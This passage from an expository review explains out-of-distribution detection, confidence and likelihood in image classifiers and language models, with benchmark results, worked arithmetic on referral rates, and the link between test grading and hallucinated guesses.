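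Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, the average reward for choosing any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is lower than the reward for abstaining. A network whose predictions drift toward these averages will therefore abstain, and theirs did so more often as they added noise to the images.

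The ordinary classifier in this comparison never abstained, but only because it had no confidence threshold. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right, so the classifier could have abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%. Another classifier had a threshold, but Kang and colleagues first recalibrated its confidence on the unfamiliar images, which an operator usually could not do.

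### Direction and magnitude

The finding that confidence falls on unusual inputs is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Kang and colleagues use inputs with unusual content but ordinary pixel values, and their theoretical analysis limits inputs to a maximum length of 1. Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction fixed and let its length grow.

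Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies every logit by a:

f(ax) = a f(x)

Suppose a two-class network of this kind produces a logit gap of 8 for a familiar image and 0.5 for a new one. Its confidence is 99.97% on the familiar image and 62% on the new one, a drop Kang and colleagues would predict. Multiplying the new image's pixel values by 20 raises its gap to 10 and the network's confidence to 99.995%. Shrinking features make the logits grow more slowly along unfamiliar directions, but unless the growth stops completely, the network will still be confident on a large enough input.

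### Detecting what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, had already proposed that a network gives a new object a low score because the object lacks familiar features. The network does not have to detect anything new. For example, a classifier of animals might have features that respond to fur, beaks and paws. A teapot would activate few of them, so all its logits would be low.

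In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, while images from the other four activated about six.

To check that the missing features belonged to the objects rather than the backgrounds, researchers trained a second classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains. They then blurred the object in each photograph but left the background sharp. Any feature that blurring weakened must have depended on the object. The lowest top logit among the new images was about 7.5 below the average for familiar images. Features that normally respond to the object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of this difference.

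If detectors respond to missing features, they should also flag familiar objects that are partly hidden. The test with blurred photographs confirmed this. Top logits separated sharp familiar objects from new ones with an AUROC of only 0.67, which fell to 0.54 when the familiar objects were blurred. Dietterich and Guyer also expect detectors to miss a new object when the photograph contains a familiar one. For example, a dog beside an unfamiliar machine would still activate the dog features.

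They also predicted that top logits would work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all features whether or not they matter for a given class. In their tests on ImageNet, AUROC was 0.73 to 0.82 for the top logit, 0.72 to 0.79 for confidence and 0.52 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance. But with Swin-T, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than confidence and the energy score, which is closely related to the top logit. Which measure works better probably depends on the network, so this comparison only weakly supports the hypothesis.

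Training on more classes improved detection of new ones. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten others as new, adding the remaining 80 to the training data raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. A network that has to distinguish more classes learns more specific features, which a new object is less likely to activate.

### Which label fits, and whether any does

When a new object shares features with a familiar class, confidence can be high. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Li and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits an input, whereas detecting new inputs requires knowing whether any label fits. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labeled many clear photographs of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

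Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of new images, FPR@95 for confidence averaged 66.5%, meaning the detector accepted about two-thirds of the new images. Three related scores also averaged over 60%. Larger models with broader training did better but still accepted many new images. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of the images, while ViT-G/14, a much larger transformer pretrained on images from the internet, accepted 56.2%.

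The mismatch causes the detector to flag some familiar images and miss some unseen ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a laptop on a desk, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 0.6. Models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance. Li and colleagues chose both groups to illustrate failures, so the results show where errors come from but don't measure how common they are.

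Krumpl and colleagues provide broader evidence by separating the familiar images that each classifier labeled correctly from those it mislabeled. The table gives AUROC for three detectors. The nearest-neighbor method measures the distance to the most similar training features, and GRAM uses feature statistics from many layers.

| Detector | Correctly labeled vs. new | Mislabeled vs. new | Correctly labeled vs. mislabeled |
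|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Confidence is the best of the three at separating new images from familiar ones that the classifier gets right. It does much worse at separating new images from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong, because those also receive low confidence. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the weighted average of the first two columns is about 0.85 for confidence, 0.88 for nearest neighbor and 0.90 for GRAM.

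These results support Li and colleagues' criticism of using confidence to detect new inputs. They are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that using a supervised classifier for this purpose is fundamentally flawed, since GRAM also relies on one and its scores were unrelated to whether the label was correct. But the new images included handwritten digits and synthetic patterns, which are easier to tell from the training photographs than photographs of a new kind of animal would be.

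### How much the features reveal

A detector may do poorly because the network's features lack the necessary information or because its score doesn't use that information. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to distinguish the features of familiar images from those of new ones. The oracle is meant to show the best result any detector could get from those features, but building it requires examples of the new images in advance.

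Even for ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call this shortfall irreducible, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. A detector with a curved boundary, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, could in principle do better with the same features.

Existing detectors did much worse than the oracle, so the features contain information that those detectors do not use. Li and colleagues raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points by keeping only the feature combinations that worked best for a given set of new images. However, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. The best detector depends on what the new inputs are, as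 it does with density models.

### New classes hidden inside ImageNet

The hardest recent benchmark comes from ImageNet's labeling errors. The ReImageNet project rechecked all 50,000 photographs in the validation set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined these in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* and identified 655 that clearly show something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Of the rest, 962 did show one of the 1,000 classes, and 980 remained ambiguous.

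Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, and confidence was not the best detector for any classifier. For one large classifier, EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images and 1.2% of a set of plant photographs. They chose the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance would probably do worse.

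These images are unusually difficult because ImageNet's original annotators mistook them for members of a known class. They also come from the same source as the training data, so they are in-distribution even though no class fits them. ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar errors, so the classifiers may have learned to classify some of these fish as electric rays.

Models that match images with text allow a more direct test of whether any known label fits. Such a model measures how similar an image is to each of the 1,000 class names and to a list of other labels. If most of the similarity goes to the other labels, the detector flags the image. For SigLIP2-g, the best of these models, the results depended heavily on the list:

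| Other labels | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the class names | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct labels of the new images | 6.0% |

The model's features therefore contain enough information to recognize nearly all of the new images if someone supplies the right names. The last row uses those names, which an operator would not have. The third row is realistic, and its improvement over the first two suggests that guessing plausible relatives of known classes is worthwhile, though the detector still misses half of the new images.

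### Referring uncertain inputs to a person

Operators often use these scores to decide which inputs a person should check. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel, close to the 1.3% that the 655 photographs make up in ImageNet's validation set. The operator refers every input with confidence below a threshold to a person. If 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones fall below that threshold, the FPR@95 is 60%.

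- Of the 100 novel inputs, the rule refers 40 and misses 60.
- Of the 9,900 familiar inputs, it refers 5%, or 495.

The person checks 535 inputs, of which 40, or about 7%, are novel. The other 60 novel inputs pass as routine. Novel inputs are eight times as likely as familiar ones to receive low confidence (40% compared with 5%), so a referral is evidence of novelty, but novel inputs are so rare that most referred inputs are still familiar. High confidence provides little reassurance, because 0.63% of the 9,465 inputs that pass are novel, compared with 1% of all inputs.

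The next table varies the share of novel inputs and the detection rate but keeps false alarms at 5%. The best detector for EVA02-L achieved the 83% detection rate on NINCO.

| Novel share | Detection rate | Inputs referred | Novel inputs referred | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 535 | 40 (7%) | 60 |
| 1% | 83% | 578 | 83 (14%) | 17 |
| 1% | 100% | 595 | 100 (17%) | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 850 | 400 (47%) | 600 |

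Even if the detector caught every novel input, it would refer five familiar inputs for each novel one, because familiar inputs are much more common. Reducing these false alarms requires a stricter threshold, which would also miss more novel inputs.

Some false alarms are still useful, because a person can correct familiar inputs that the classifier has mislabeled. If 70% of the 495 familiar inputs had wrong labels, a person checking them would correct about 350 labels, nearly nine times the number of novel inputs found. With a score like GRAM, which is unrelated to whether the label is correct, a classifier with 76% accuracy would have mislabeled only about 120 of the 495. An operator who wants to catch any unreliable answer may therefore prefer confidence even if another score is better at finding new classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing detectors on both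 kinds of error together, since a deployed system encounters both.

An operator cannot safely take the 40% from a public benchmark. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors with strong results on CIFAR and ImageNet do worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

The false alarm rate can also change after deployment. If fog or a dirty lens makes familiar objects harder to recognize, confidence will tend to fall, as it did on Kang and colleagues' noisy photographs. If 10% of familiar inputs then fell below the threshold, the person would have to check 1,030 inputs to find the same 40 novel ones.

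## Probability and confidence in language models on unfamiliar input

A language model assigns probabilities to text and answers questions, so either failure could occur in it. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

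An operator could look for a warning in the likelihood of the input text, the probability of the answer, or the confidence the answer expresses in words. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist and the model replies "March 7". The question is ordinary English, so its likelihood is unremarkable. The reply expresses no doubt, even though the model may have spread its probability over all the days of the year, which would give this answer a probability well under 1%.

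The ReLU theorem has no direct counterpart for language models, because tokens come from a fixed list, so they cannot grow without limit, and a transformer's normalization layers bound its internal values. Any confidence a language model shows on unfamiliar text must therefore have a different cause.

### The likelihood of the input text

Likelihood inversion does occur in text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned open language models on posts from internet newsgroups. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialized collection. They then compared the likelihood of a text with a likelihood ratio:

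log p_tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

A low value suggests that x is new. The reference here is the model before fine-tuning, which had already learned from a huge range of text, instead of a model trained on corrupted data. Using it means guessing that new inputs will be ordinary language on some other subject.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Familiar text | New text | Likelihood | Ratio |
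|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from movie reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full movie reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Company email | Spam email | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

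The 0.008 in the first row is even worse than Glow's result on house numbers, but the cause is different. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this inversion to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences. Every token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so longer texts have lower likelihoods. At 4 bits per token, a 20-token sentence takes 80 bits and a 300-token post takes 1,200. Length cannot explain the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because their images are all the same size.

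The length of the posts may also have helped the ratio. If fine-tuning saves 0.2 bits per token on newsgroup posts, a 300-token post gets a log ratio of 60 bits, but a 20-token post gets only 4 bits and is easier to confuse with new text. The perfect scores on newsgroup posts may not carry over to short messages. On the requests of 150 kinds, the ratio reached 0.917, while a method that used the labels of those kinds reached 0.982.

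The ratio did worse than likelihood on spam text messages. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages are unlike ordinary language of any kind. Both models give these messages low probability, so the low probability that would make them stand out cancels in the ratio. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on spam, AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000. As with images, the ratio works best when the operator already has examples of the new inputs.

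### Repetitive text

The counterpart of a single-color image would be repetitive text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did not test such text, but a rough calculation shows why it could wrongly pass a likelihood threshold. Suppose a 10-token sentence appears 30 times in a row. At 4 bits per token, the first copy takes 40 bits. The other 290 tokens are easy to predict, and if each takes 0.1 bits, the whole text takes 69 bits, compared with 1,200 for ordinary text of the same length.

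Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would correct for length but not for repetition, because repeated text also takes far fewer bits per token. The likelihood ratio between the pretrained and fine-tuned models should do better. Both models would predict the repeats easily, so their log-likelihoods would nearly cancel, just as an image compressor's file size offsets the high likelihood of a plain image. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

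### The perplexity of a summary

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens. For an output y of T tokens, given an input x, it is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | earlier tokens, x))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 to three successive tokens, the perplexity is about 4.6, the same as for a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity means that the model gave its output higher probability.

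In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether high perplexity reveals an unfamiliar input. They fine-tuned a model to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence, then gave it other kinds of text. They measured the perplexity of the summaries the model wrote, which reflects the probability of the summary rather than of the input.

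They compared perplexity with a distance between internal representations. To compute it, they average the vectors in the network's final layer over all the tokens of the input or of the output. They fit one Gaussian to these averages for the training data and another for general web text, then subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the web-text Gaussian from the distance to the training Gaussian. Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio computed on features. These are the AUROC results:

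| New text | Perplexity of output | Distance, output | Distance, input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Perplexity worked fairly well on text very different from news, but summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. This may be partly because, as Ren, Luo and colleagues report, the model's entire summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be easy to predict token by token, so it may have low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary. Image models similarly assign too high a probability to plain images.

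Perplexity did worse on translation from English to French. Its AUROC on nine test sets ranged from 0.343 to 0.657, while the distance between input representations scored about 0.80 or more on eight of them. Every method failed to flag legal text as unfamiliar, but this did little harm because the model translated the text well. The legal text also shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other new set did.

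An operator may care more about whether a summary is good than about whether the article is new. Ren, Luo and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured how well perplexity agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat conversations. Ignoring ties, the summary with lower perplexity was rated higher in about 63% of pairs for BBC articles and 53% for chats. Perplexity was therefore almost useless for judging the quality of chat summaries, where a warning would matter most.

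The output distance had a τ of just 0.053 on BBC articles but 0.385 when the four sources were combined, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Adding the two rankings together raised τ to 0.415. The distance mostly identifies kinds of text that the model summarizes badly, while perplexity helps to rank summaries of familiar articles.

These models had a clear training task and a known set of training articles. Unfamiliar input is harder to define for a general chatbot trained on much of the internet, and its developer may not publish the training data an operator would need to fit the first Gaussian.

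### Scoring answers with a likelihood ratio

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also computed the ratio for a fine-tuned model's answer to a question, because a short question contains little text to score. A model fine-tuned on mathematics gave strange answers to questions on other subjects. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of the states have them and gave "30" as its final answer.

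The table gives AUROC for a mathematics model and a law model. "Answer given question" is the ratio for the answer when both models are also given the question.

| Model | New questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | About short passages | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Yes or no | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | Everyday physical tasks | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
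| Law | About short passages | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Law | Yes or no | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law | Everyday physical tasks | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The AUROC of 0.130 for questions means the ratio usually ranked them in the wrong order. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this poor result to the questions being short, but if short questions gave too little information, the AUROC would be near 0.5. Another possible reason is that developers often fine-tune such models to predict only the answers, which would leave the likelihoods of the questions poorly trained.

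Only the score based on the answer alone did better than chance in all six rows. An operator who chose the best score for the mathematics model and then used it on the law model would have ranked familiar and new questions in almost exactly the reverse order in the last row.

### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

A question can also be unfamiliar because it asks for a fact the model never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that models answer such questions with a blind guess learned during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data contain questions the model cannot answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what the answers to those questions tend to look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other questions it cannot answer. Image classifiers similarly drift toward a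 constant guess, but their guess comes from the whole training set.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how little probability the model had given to the correct answer before fine-tuning. They trained one model on data in which all four letters were equally common among the answers to unfamiliar questions, and another on data in which those answers were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The two models differed only in their unfamiliar training examples.

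Low confidence would therefore be a useful warning from the first model and a weaker one from the second. Kang, Wallace and colleagues ran the same experiment with reward models, which score other models' answers, by training them to predict whether an answer was correct. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, the predictions for unfamiliar test examples moved toward "correct", whether or not those test answers were right, and when the training examples were all wrong answers, the predictions moved toward "wrong". A model can thus become confident on unfamiliar inputs because of a pattern in its fine-tuning data, even when no input is extreme in size.

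The same mechanism can teach a model to decline to answer. In a trivia experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they trained a model with the same number of "I don't know" labels but did not match them to unfamiliar questions, it gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to match what the model being trained has failed to learn, so labels that suit one model may not suit another.

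Rewards had a similar effect. With reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. A random guess among four options is then worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when declining also carried a 3-point penalty, but increasingly declined when there was no penalty for doing so. More recently, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

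### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that declining to answer is then never the best choice, because even a very unlikely guess has a positive expected score. On average, a model that picks a random date for each of 365 unknown birthdays will get about one right and make about 364 false statements, yet score higher than a model that admits it does not know any of them.

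Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions to each question and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2), so an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should decline.

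The proposal tests a model's confidence through its behavior, so the model does not have to report a number. As the confidence target rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the share of its answers that are correct should stay above the target. This test also avoids measuring confidence by the probability of an answer's exact wording. A model can phrase one correct answer in many ways, so each wording may have low probability even if the model would almost always give that answer.

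The argument shows that ordinary grading creates an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Asking a model not to guess may have no effect. When Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. None of the answers expressed uncertainty, but a user could have detected it by repeating the question.

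### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation company, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

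A model can know a lot and still have a high rate, as GPT-6.2 Astra does. Its accuracy on this test is second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The rate also differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% wrong. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that rarely attempts an answer.

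| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 74 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 7.5% |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 13% | 23% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but there is more reason to doubt the answers it does give. Small models can do very well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, with under 2 billion parameters, came third at 8%, and in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis a model with about 1 billion parameters came first at 1%.

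The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the nine questions it had not fully answered, its rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20) with the same number of false answers.

Developers can change the rate considerably from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that guessing has increased since September. Its widely used overall ranking of models now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so it penalizes wrong guesses to some extent.

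Other figures called hallucination rates can measure something else. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Both figures are too far from 51% to be comparable with it.

### Missing facts and unfamiliar inputs

A model can lack a fact even when the question is familiar, and a detector of unfamiliar text would not flag such a question. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens on data from the training distribution. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that it does not decline to answer. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out, and a single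 mention is usually not enough to learn one.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues describe missing knowledge as a shift away from the pretraining data, and deliberately keep the style of their test questions the same as in fine-tuning. When a question instead falls outside the fine-tuning data, they expect a different failure, in which the model tends to produce nonsense rather than a plausible falsehood. The mathematics model's answer about nuclear power plants is an example of this. The facts are common knowledge, and the model stated that 30 states have such plants, but its fine-tuning had covered only mathematics problems.

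A low guessing rate on factual questions does not show that a model can recognize unfamiliar input. Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts as a separate cause of errors, and their example asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model trained to decline when it lacks a fact could still get this question wrong, because answering it requires no obscure fact.
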